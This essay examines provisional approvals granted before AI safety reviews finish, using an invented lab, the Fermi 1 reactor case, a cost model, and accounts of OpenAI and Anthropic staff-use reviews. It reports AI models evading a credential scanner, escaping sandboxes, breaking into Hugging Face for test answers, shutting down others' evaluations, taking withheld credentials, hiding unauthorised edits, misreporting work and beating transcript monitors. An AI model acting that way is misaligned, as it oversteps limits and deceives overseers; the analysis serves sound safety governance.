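# Provisional approvals before a safety review is complete, and how they become routine bypasses

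## What a provisional approval is and how it differs from a staged release

A provisional approval is permission to build, use or sell a system before its safety review is complete, on the understanding that the review will be finished later. Authorities in nuclear power, medicine, spaceflight, military aviation and government computing have granted them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice whenever a new model is ready to use before its tests are finished. Provisional approvals have legitimate uses, but they can remain in force after people lose interest in finishing the review, and if this happens often enough, the review may stop mattering.

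In an invented case, an AI lab has trained a model that writes code, and its engineers want to use it. The lab's rules require three sets of tests before staff can use any model. These cover what the model can do, how well the lab has secured it against theft, and whether it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developer and users intend and does not, say, hide its errors or work around restrictions. The first two sets are finished, but the alignment tests need another two weeks. Meanwhile, the head of research lets 200 employees use the model for 14 days, provided they keep it away from systems that serve customers and the lab logs every session.

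The lab's *safety review* consists of the tests and the judgement somebody must make about their results. A *sign-off* is the recorded decision, by a named person or body, that the review is complete and its result acceptable. The head of research has given a provisional approval, and there is no sign-off yet. The approval's *conditions*, which the holder must meet to keep it, are the logging and the ban on customer systems. On day 14 the lab can sign off, take the model away, or grant a *renewal*, which extends the approval with the tests still unfinished. *Downstream users* are people and organisations outside the developer that use the system or build on it, so the 200 employees don't count. If on day ten the lab also gave the model to a company that makes programming tools, that company would be a downstream user, and ending the trial would then break its product.

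Under these definitions, a safety review is whatever the organisation itself requires for a given use, so the same sequence of events can count as a provisional approval at one company and not at another. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told a survey of AI companies that external safety tests had finished only after broad use by its own staff, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025). If OpenAI required those tests before staff use, it let staff start before the review was complete. If it required them only before public release, staff use may have begun after a complete but less thorough review. Another company in the survey reported no formal risk management requirements for staff use, and without a required review there can be no provisional approval. A company could therefore eliminate provisional approvals by reducing its requirements. The recommendations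 in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing companies' internal use of AI, would prevent this. They call for developers' safety policies to cover staff use explicitly and to include tests before such use for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

### Four arrangements that look alike

In a *staged release*, the developer widens access step by step and finishes the review for each step before that step begins. The lab in the example could have completed a small review for 20 engineers on an isolated machine, then a larger one for 200 on the company network. The larger review would still be open while the 20 worked, which is probably why people confuse staged releases with provisional approvals. But the lab would have finished reviewing every use already under way.

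A *waiver* is a decision that a requirement need not apply in a given case. The lab might conclude that the new model differs so little from its tested predecessor that fresh alignment tests would waste time. Even if the lab is wrong, it has no tests outstanding and nothing to revisit on day 14. People can also use a model with no approval at all, as when an engineer finds it on a shared server and starts working with it.

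| Arrangement | Who decides | What the decider knows when use begins | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The person or body that signs off each step | Full results for this step, less about later ones | A dated sign-off for every step |
| Provisional approval | Whoever has authority to permit early use | Some results, and which tests are still running | The permission and its conditions, then a sign-off, renewal or withdrawal |
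| Waiver | Whoever has authority over the requirement | That the test will not happen, and the argument for doing without it | A written reason, if the organisation insists on one |
| No approval | Nobody, or the user alone | Whatever the user happens to have noticed | Access logs at best |

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell a staged release from a provisional approval. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a new model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That timetable is equally consistent with a staged release that had a separate review for each step, a provisional approval for the first group while tests were running, or a single finished review followed by a gradual rollout as servers came online. To distinguish them, one needs to know not only the dates of access but also which tests the developer required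 for each step and when those tests finished. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI's set of recommended practices for AI developers, comes close to the strict sense of staging, because it tells developers planning a phased rollout to choose the guidance for their current stage and revisit it as the release progresses.

Published examples of waivers are harder to find, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, contains a similar clause. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective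 than the rival's. The clause lowers a requirement rather than removing it, but it has the main merit of a proper waiver because the company must take a public position that others can dispute. A provisional approval gives critics much less to dispute, because everyone involved agrees that the tests are necessary and says they will be done.

### The stages of an AI model's release, and who decides

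OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next. In *research*, the company trains, tests and uses the model inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In *internal deployment*, employees use it for practical work. In *external deployment*, people and organisations outside the company can use it. It helps to split this last stage into a *limited release* to a selected group of outside users, often called a preview, and a *general release* to everyone the developer is willing to serve.

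Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Partnership on AI notes that the developer then effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with them. A provisional approval to publish weights is therefore hardly provisional, because the developer could not withdraw them if the model later failed a test.

The public hears least about the step from research to internal deployment. At OpenAI, employees can then connect a model to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of the company's three-stage scheme. Lawmakers have started to treat this step as a separate decision. Statutes in California and New York require large developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide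 to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. It is unclear whether use by 200 employees for 14 days would count as extensive. Transformer also reports that neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, so each company decides what its review covers, and the checks before staff use differ from lab to lab.

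Decisions tend to move to more senior people as access widens. During research, the team that trains the model commonly makes the day-to-day choices within company limits. Letting staff use the model requires approval from someone with wider authority, such as a head of research or of safety. The company's top leaders commonly decide on limited and general releases, because these can affect customers and the firm's reputation.

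OpenAI has published more detail than most companies about how it divides the work between reviewer, decision-maker and board. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, each covered model first goes through automated tests. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which helps establish whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. A Safeguards Report covers the protections around the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reads both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use, if they substantially extend what AI can do.

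The advisory group is not independent of the people it advises. Leadership appoints its chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". The teams that supply it with evidence answer to the same management. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported in August 2026 that this work had been reorganised, though OpenAI disputes the account. The article also gives the argument for spreading such work out, which is that warnings can pile up in a central risk team without anyone acting on them.

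The board is the stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers, though the record is short. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the oversight of OpenAI by its nonprofit parent, recounts testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had many other times asked for information or more data before a final review. This testimony concerns the timing of models and leaves open how much the committee hears about early use by staff.

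Provisional approval, meaning permission to begin while the evaluation continues, has no official place in this framework. The advisory group can be confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different terms of deployment. Provisional approval can still come about if the group asks for more evaluation and leadership goes ahead anyway. This differs from overruling a finished review, because a chief executive who releases a model despite a negative recommendation has decided with full information, perhaps badly, and has to take responsibility for the decision. If the release comes before the recommendation, the chief executive can say that the safety question is still open.

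A completed review and a provisional approval also leave different records. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds a written justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This is still a sign-off, because the company has finished its review and stated what might reopen it. A provisional approval comes with no such justification. Outsiders mostly depend on the *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on dangerous capabilities, protections and internal deployment, but when a card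 comes out with the public release, outsiders can learn about staff use from it only after that use has begun.

Parts of this arrangement are changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's highest risk level, Critical, for cybersecurity. The 2025 text requires sufficient safeguards for such models during development, regardless of release plans. For the most capable systems, the question of starting before a review ends can therefore come up while the model is still in research. The division of roles has not changed so far. In November OpenAI still described an advisory group that may review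 these judgements and a board committee that oversees them.

### From early permission to routine bypass

An early approval can be justified. Tests imitate working conditions imperfectly, and some faults show up only when people give a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited, monitored staff use exposed faults that the company's tests had missed. The company then paused access, improved the safeguards and restored limited use. Waiting also has drawbacks, which are greater when the system would itself prevent harm. The head of research in the invented case may well have made the right decision on day one.

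The trouble develops in three steps. First, somebody gives permission early. Second, the review slips, perhaps because an alignment test produces an ambiguous result and needs a second run, or because the people running it move to the next model. Nobody presses them to finish, because the engineers who wanted the model already have it. Third, the 200 employees keep using the model. By day 14 they have built it into the scripts that assemble and check the lab's software, so withdrawing it would halt work they could do without it two weeks earlier. This growing dependence, which makes the model harder to withdraw, is called *entrenchment*. The head of research renews the approval, then renews it again two weeks later.

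If the alignment tests never finish, the result is the same as if the lab had waived them, except that nobody argued that they were unnecessary or signed a statement saying so. If this happens with one model, it is a lapse that a determined manager can fix. If it keeps happening with later models, teams learn that the review will not stop them and begin to plan their work around early permission. The lab then has a *routine bypass*, in which provisional approval is the normal way to proceed and the full review no longer decides anything, though it may still have staff and a budget and may sometimes be completed.

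## Deciding whether use may begin before the review ends

Provisional approval is better than waiting if the system turns out to be sound, as most systems from a competent developer probably are. People disagree about how much weight to give the cases where the system is unsound, and about whether an organisation will act on bad news about a system it already relies on.

### The case for starting early

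Waiting has drawbacks even when the review finds nothing wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security in the environments where it trains and tests its models, and the work caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Delay also harms people outside the company. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If so, defenders must use a weaker model for as long as a sound one is held back. Vaccines are the standard example of delay harming outsiders. In a 2021 revision of their economic analysis *Regulation with Experimentation* (2018), Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani argue that a COVID-19 vaccine benefits so many people besides its maker that regulators should approve it sooner and do more of their learning afterwards.

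OpenAI goes further and argues that use itself makes AI safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to arrive in a single jump. Safety then meant treating existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, and OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It calls this *iterative deployment* and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had drawn a similar lesson from its first two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, beginning in June 2020, when it found that people often misused the models in ways other than those it had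 feared most.

The most detailed evidence comes from the staff trial that OpenAI paused and later resumed in 2026. The model could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, which suggests what a developer gives up by leaving such a model unused. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. When a security scanner stopped it from using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. Each step could have looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI used such incidents to build new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on, they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour,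 and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

The trial is good evidence that tests miss things, but weaker evidence for starting use before the tests end, since staff would presumably have found these failures even if every test had finished first. Starting early mainly lets reviewers learn what to look for sooner, while they can still change the review. If an engineer in the invented lab catches the model disguising a credential on day three, the alignment testers have 11 days left to look for similar behavior.

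A developer can also learn from use through a staged release. OpenAI accepts that its stage-by-stage reviews slow its releases, and it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Iterative deployment therefore supports releasing in small steps. It supports provisional approval only where the remaining tests would take a long time or early users would tell the testers something they could not easily find out themselves.

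The other main argument for early use is that it can be limited to a small group. OpenAI's statement of principles mentions constrained environments and access limited to trusted users as ways to keep learning from riskier models. A small trial does less damage if the model is bad, but it also reveals less about the model. If the 200 employees each open one session a day for 14 days, a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions has only about a one in four chance of appearing in the resulting 2,800. A small group can also affect many other people, since employees can connect a model to code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 reported. One engineer with an agent that can change the company's shared code may put more people at risk than a thousand users who can only chat with it.

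### The case against

Employees in a trial can know that they are using an unfinished product, but the people affected by what it does often can't. During one OpenAI evaluation, the company told the long-running model to post its results only on Slack. The model was working on a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, whose instructions were to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the other contestants probably benefited, but none of them had agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious case of outsiders bearing the risk of a company's tests. Both incidents happened during evaluations, so they show more about the reach of such models than about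 early approval itself.

Defenders of early use can reply that outsiders do not consent to delay either, and that people who would have benefited from a sound system lose out without being asked. This is a fair reply, so I think lack of consent does not settle the matter.

The decision-maker's incentives are a bigger worry. A developer gets much of the benefit of starting early, while others bear part of the harm. Henry and colleagues analyze the extreme case of a firm that earns the same whether its product is good or bad because customers cannot tell the difference. Without regulation, such a firm would do no testing, start selling at once and never withdraw the product. Real developers have reputations to lose, so they should behave better, but they still have incentives to test too little, start selling too early and withdraw too late.

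Some releases, such as published weights, also cannot be undone. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them, so OpenAI's statement of principles calls for considering, before sharing a model's weights, how a malicious party might modify the model. Developers can also lose control of weights they haven't published. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before sale. A drug that fails its trials goes unused and poses little risk, but others could steal an unreleased model and use it. Even a brief leak can be irreversible. OpenAI quickly took down its model's GitHub post, but contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

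Many systems are neither fully reversible nor irreversible, because an organisation could withdraw them at some expense. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a regulator that learns how harmful an activity is only after it starts, when undoing it is costly. The paper works out when such a regulator should commit in advance to leaving its decision alone. Such a commitment would defeat the purpose of a provisional approval, since starting early is justified only because somebody will review the decision later.

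The last objection is that a later review may do no good. Once a system is entrenched, it is hard to withdraw, and the people in charge may also judge the evidence differently. A finding that would have stopped the system before launch may now seem manageable to them. American judges argued over this possibility more than sixty years ago in a case about a nuclear reactor.

### The reactor near Detroit

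In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a relatively new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, granted a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing. Its own safety advisers had been noncommittal at best about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to operate it until the company had submitted a final report showing reasonable assurance that the finished design would not endanger the public.

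Three labour unions challenged the permit, but the Commission kept it in force after long hearings. The unions went to court, and in 1960 a federal appeals court agreed with them that the full safety finding had to come before construction. The judges thought it highly probable that the company would get an operating licence if the construction permit stood, according to their opinion on Justia.

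The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on the difference between two safety findings in the Commission's regulations. To permit construction, the Commission needed enough information to be reasonably assured that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at that site without undue risk. To permit operation, it had to be satisfied with the final design of the actual reactor. Brennan accepted that the first finding could be less certain than the second, reasoning that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve a seemingly unsolvable problem during construction.

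The unions feared that the Commission would be unable to ignore an enormous investment when it made the second finding. Brennan replied that the company was building at its own risk and might lose everything it spent. The company and the government conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment. The safety advisers would also have to report publicly before any licence was issued, and the unions could demand a hearing and go back to court. The reactor could then reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each. The Court would not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers or that all these safeguards would fail.

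Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He read the statute as requiring the safety finding before construction, and he wanted it there because "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". That momentum came partly from the wish to rescue the investment, he wrote, and partly from the agency's wish not to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the law in 1954. Industry witnesses had the opposite worry, that a company might spend heavily and then be refused a licence. Congress did not change the wording, and Brennan took this as evidence that a construction permit did not guarantee a licence.

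Brennan and Douglas were partly answering different questions. Brennan described what the Commission could lawfully consider, while Douglas predicted how officials would behave. They could both be right, because a rule against weighing money already spent is hard to enforce. An official swayed by the investment can sincerely describe the decision as a judgement about safety. The company filled the reactor with sodium coolant in December 1960, six months before the Supreme Court ruled, according to *Fermi*, a site history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the present regulator.

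The reactor, Fermi 1, first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963 and received its high-power licence in December 1965. On 5 October 1966, while the reactor was running at about 30% of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down. A loose zirconium plate had blocked the coolant beneath two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. Touran (2022), an engineer, puts the obstruction at 97%. The accident caused no abnormal release of radioactivity, and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later.

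The plate was part of a safety feature. Late in the design, engineers had put cone-shaped guides on the reactor floor, partly to spread out molten fuel in an accident, and clad them in zirconium to protect them from the heat, as the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016) recounts. Touran dates the installation to 1959, after the Commission's hearings on the permit had ended. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, engineers later concluded that the accident the plates guarded against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible.

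The accident does not prove that Douglas was right, because the fuel melted after the Commission had completed its safety review and issued a licence. That gives some support to OpenAI's argument that operation reveals faults that reviews miss. The Commission did grant the licence, as Douglas expected, but it would also have done so if it had simply found the reactor acceptable. It is more telling that operation exposed the fault months before the accident and the staff kept running the reactor. In June and August 1966, workers measured coolant temperatures up to nearly 50% above normal at the outlets of some assemblies. The staff suspected a blockage, moved some assemblies around to investigate, and brought the reactor back to power.

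Fermi 1 was also a mild form of provisional approval. The 1956 permit put the company's money at risk, but the public was not in danger because no nuclear reaction was taking place in the reactor. When an AI lab lets people use a model before its review ends, it takes on both the problem of momentum and the danger from the model.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the review takes *T* weeks and the system has a serious flaw with probability *p*. A sound system produces a benefit *B* each week, and a flawed one does net harm *L* each week. The expected value of using the system during the review is then *T*[(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*].

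When the review ends, a sound system stays in use under either plan. So does a flawed system whose flaw the review misses. The plans differ only if the system is flawed and the review finds the flaw, which it does with probability *d*. An organisation that waited now refuses the system. One that started early has to withdraw it, which it does with probability *r*. Otherwise the flawed system stays in use for another *H* weeks. The gain from starting early, compared with waiting, is therefore:

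Gain = *T*[(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*] − *p* · *d* · (1 − *r*) · *L* · *H*

Suppose a review takes ten weeks and a system has a 2% chance of a serious flaw. A sound system produces 1 unit of benefit a week, and a flawed one does 20 units of harm. The review finds 90% of flaws, and a system found to be flawed stays in use for another 100 weeks unless the organisation withdraws it. These figures are invented, but they are fairly favourable to early use, since 98 systems in 100 are sound. Use during the review produces an average benefit of 10 × (0.98 − 0.40) = 5.8 units. The expected harm after the review is 0.02 × 0.9 × 20 × 100 = 36 units, multiplied by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the chance that the organisation withdraws a system found to be flawed. The net gain is 5.8 − 36(1 − *r*), so early use is better than waiting only if *r* is above about 0.84. An organisation that withdraws three out of four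 such systems would do better to wait. If it has published the weights, *r* is effectively zero, and starting early loses 30.2 units on average.

The answer is sensitive to the weekly harm:

| Weekly harm *L* | Value of ten weeks' early use | Loss if the organisation never withdraws a flawed system | Chance of withdrawal needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4 | 3.6 | None |
| 10 | 7.8 | 18 | 0.57 |
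| 20 | 5.8 | 36 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 72 | 0.98 |

The first row shows why it matters who does the calculation. Suppose the true harm is 20 units a week, but the developer bears only 2 of them and outsiders bear the rest. A careful and honest developer would then calculate that it gains from starting early, even if it never withdraws anything. Once the weekly harm exceeds 49 units, early use is not worth the risk even if withdrawal is certain, because the losses during the ten weeks outweigh the gains.

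The formula assumes that an organisation always refuses a system if it finds a flaw before any use. This favours waiting, because managers who have promised a product to customers may feel pressure to launch it despite a flaw. The formula also assumes that early use has no effect on the review. An organisation can drop both assumptions by comparing the chance that each plan ends with a flawed system out of use. In the example, waiting keeps out 90% of flawed systems. Early use loses 0.4 units for each percentage point below that, so the 5.8 units it gains during the review offset a shortfall of up to 14.5 points. Early use therefore has to remove at least 75.5% of flawed systems to do as well as waiting.

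If the organisation that waits would refuse only 95% of the flawed systems it finds, it keeps out 85.5% of all flawed systems, and the target for early use drops to 71%. If early users help the reviewers find every flaw, the organisation needs to withdraw only 75.5% of the flawed systems it finds, instead of 84%. This assumption probably makes early use look better than it is, because an organisation that waits will also learn from real use later. But if early use makes people lose interest in the review and finish it only 80% of the time, the chance of finding a flaw falls from 90% to 72%, and even withdrawing every flawed system it finds would not be enough.

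*r* is the hardest input to estimate. OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can take a model away from its own staff, but a single case is weak evidence of how often organisations do so.

### Approval with a right to withdraw

Henry and colleagues treat the same choice as a problem of when to stop learning. Their model begins with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's benefits and harms. The planner has a belief *q*, the probability that a product is good, and updates it as noisy evidence comes in. Evidence costs money before release and is free afterward, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays in use.

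The best policy has three thresholds. Before release, the planner abandons the product if *q* falls to the lowest threshold, releases it if *q* rises to the highest, and otherwise keeps testing. After release, the planner withdraws the product if *q* falls to the middle threshold. With the benefit and harm from the worked example, the expected benefit of using a product for a week equals the expected harm when *q* is 20/21, or about 95%. The planner would not necessarily release the product at that point, because more testing might still be worthwhile.

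The model makes early release look safer than the worked example does, mainly because it assumes the planner can withdraw a product at no cost and can commit to doing so at a given threshold. In the worked example, this corresponds to *r* = 1, where early use gains 5.8 units. The paper notes that a cost of withdrawal could be added, and that regulators struggle to monitor drugs closely enough to withdraw them in time. Its policy conclusions are therefore most useful to an organisation that can already withdraw products reliably.

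The analysis then adds a firm that pays for the testing and cares about its own profit. A regulator can make the firm pay for harm (liability), order the product off the market, or require approval before release. If the regulator relies on liability alone and sets it at the level that makes the firm withdraw at the right time, the firm releases too early, because it earns less from a good product than society does and so has too little reason to test. But if the regulator commits to removing a failing product and information is cheap enough, the firm delays release to avoid an early removal. For AI, this suggests that a credible threat to withdraw a model might also improve testing before its release.

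Henry and colleagues recommend lenient approval standards when a good product brings large benefits that its maker cannot capture, because a strict standard would make testing so unrewarding that the firm might abandon it. When those outside benefits are small, they recommend liability without such leniency. Advanced AI could arguably be treated like vaccines because its benefits may spread widely, but the argument for leniency depends on the risk that the developer will abandon the product. A lab that has already trained a model and needs two more weeks of tests is unlikely to do that, so the case for early use has to rest on the value of having the model two weeks sooner.

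### Where AI fits the theory badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI meets the conditions that make approval work for medicines. Drug regulators know what product they are judging, can see that a company is testing it, and have well-understood ways to measure common dangers such as liver damage. Each of these is harder with AI. Developers and customers can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new software, so it may be unclear whether a test of last month's version applies to this month's. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

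Carpenter and Ezell distinguish harms that people can list but can't assign probabilities to from harms that nobody has imagined yet, and they expect AI to produce both. Nobody can therefore look up the 2% in the worked example, but a decision-maker can still calculate how low the chance of a serious flaw must be for early use to be worthwhile. With the same benefit and harm, and with certain withdrawal, it must be below 1 in 21, which is just under 5%. The head of research in the invented lab may be unable to estimate the chance, but should be able to say whether the finished tests justify confidence that it is below that threshold. If they don't, the case for waiting is strong even without considering momentum.

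Drug approvals also suggest that work promised for later may not get done. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter and Ezell cite, tracked the studies that companies had committed to do on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. These drugs had already passed a full review, so the missing studies were additions to that review, and unfinished tests under a provisional approval might get more attention. But drug companies answer to an outside regulator, and because most of their profit comes from new products, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. A lab that approves its own models has no such agency unless its board or a government takes on the role.

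## Approving a new model for use by the developer's own staff

A lab regulates itself most clearly when it decides whether its employees may use a new model. Outsiders usually don't know the model exists, so they can't object. The people who want access are colleagues of the people who would have to refuse it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they make this decision, and both introduced a blocking alignment check for it only in 2026.

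Staff use needs its own approval because employees get a model when its developer knows least about it, and researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of public ones. Transformer warns that a malicious employee could use an internal model to launch a cyberattack, or have it send its own weights to a foreign government. A model could also do damage without a malicious user, since it may be working on the company's own research. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. A model that altered experiments or hid awkward results could distort the tests of its successors, and researchers might not notice because they rarely know the right answer in advance.

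Companies' release rules covered internal use poorly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at its Critical level. At the level below, High, the company promises only to reduce the risk sufficiently before deploying a model. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to publish a new discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Apart from the staff-only agents that OpenAI's framework covers, a powerful model could be in use inside either company for weeks before the main duties applied.

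### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let employees work with a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, and they could connect it to coding agents that take many actions without asking permission. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that the company worried it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic kept a model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, while a team spent 24 hours looking for signs of misalignment. Only a small testing group had access during that time.

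The team came from the company's alignment, security and interpretability groups (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model). They ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel:

- An automated audit placed the model in simulated situations and scored its behaviour. The team also ran a variant in which they suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test.
- Other tests measured whether it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down.
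- The team gave it a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents and monitored what it did.
- They reviewed its recent behaviour in training.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block. Staff got the model on 24 February 2026.

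The reviewers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and they recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it received a malicious instruction and told the user about it instead of acting on it. There were also warning signs. The model was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without leaving a written trace. It sometimes misrepresented its own work, for instance by reporting steps it had not carried out or knowingly handing in an incorrect proof.

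Anthropic later described the exercise as a coarse check on the most acute risks. It had not tested the model hard enough in long sessions of independent work, which were the team's greatest concern. Very long sessions are hard to simulate convincingly with the automated auditor, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a great many sessions to see one. The company also wanted to limit access during the test, but a small group could not reproduce the variety of work that employees would later give the model. Because the deadline was short, the reviewers focused on the most blatant failures. They also needed a practice run on an earlier version to fix problems with the tests. Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

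The most serious behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. The model also published an employee's internal code on a public page against that person's wishes, and several times it obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. Once, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic concedes it did not know the level of risk when it first gave staff these versions. It ultimately judged the risk manageable, but called the surprise "a concerning precedent".

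Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card on 7 April, assesses the dangers from misalignment more fully. The company rated the overall risk very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made Mythos Preview significantly dangerous, but it judged that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. That judgement also applies to the 24-hour review, because the most concerning early behaviour appeared when employees used the model in complex settings, and the company's tests had missed it.

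The same assessment also shows how much Anthropic's conclusions depend on staff use. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested. Anthropic relied mainly on monitored staff use to avoid being misled in this way. It also used what it learned from employees to design new training exercises, which penalised the model for exceeding its permissions or taking destructive shortcuts. Staff use is therefore partly a test, and Anthropic cannot gather some of the evidence for a full alignment assessment until staff use begins.

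Staff use works as a test only if somebody notices when the model misbehaves. Anthropic relied mainly on other Claude models to read transcripts afterwards and pass the most worrying ones to researchers, who reviewed about 50 a week. A staff member from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat this system. The version in place during early staff use withstood about half of the attacker's medium-effort strategies. A later version, which could reason in writing before judging a transcript, withstood about three quarters. The attacker's best strategy beat both versions almost every time. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring after the fact is also little help against irreversible actions.

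Under the definitions used here, the 24-hour review was a sign-off for staff use and one step in a staged release. Anthropic completed the check it required before agentic use and recorded a decision. It had not yet finished the alignment assessment it published six weeks later, but it did not require that assessment for staff use. An outsider could reasonably call the six weeks a provisional approval in substance, because staff were already using the model widely while the company was still gathering evidence about its danger. The early check at least gave the company a decision to compare with later events, and without it Anthropic might have had less reason to publish such a candid list of what it missed.

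Anthropic's first company-wide Risk Report under its revised policy came out at around the time staff got Mythos Preview, but the most capable model it discussed was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders have reason to ask why, especially since Anthropic describes these reports as covering all of its models at the time of publication. The most likely explanation is that the policy requires an update when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and giving one to employees does not count as a release. Anthropic published its updated analysis in April, when it announced access for a small group of outside partners. If this explanation is right, the company followed its policy even though its public account of its most capable model was out of date.

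### OpenAI's pauses and gates

OpenAI tightened its rules for staff use after a series of incidents. By 20 July 2026, it had already paused and restored staff access to its long-running model. The next day, it announced a worse incident that had occurred during a test of cyberattack skills. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, all without their guardrails, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and datasets. The models did this to get the test answers, according to Transformer.

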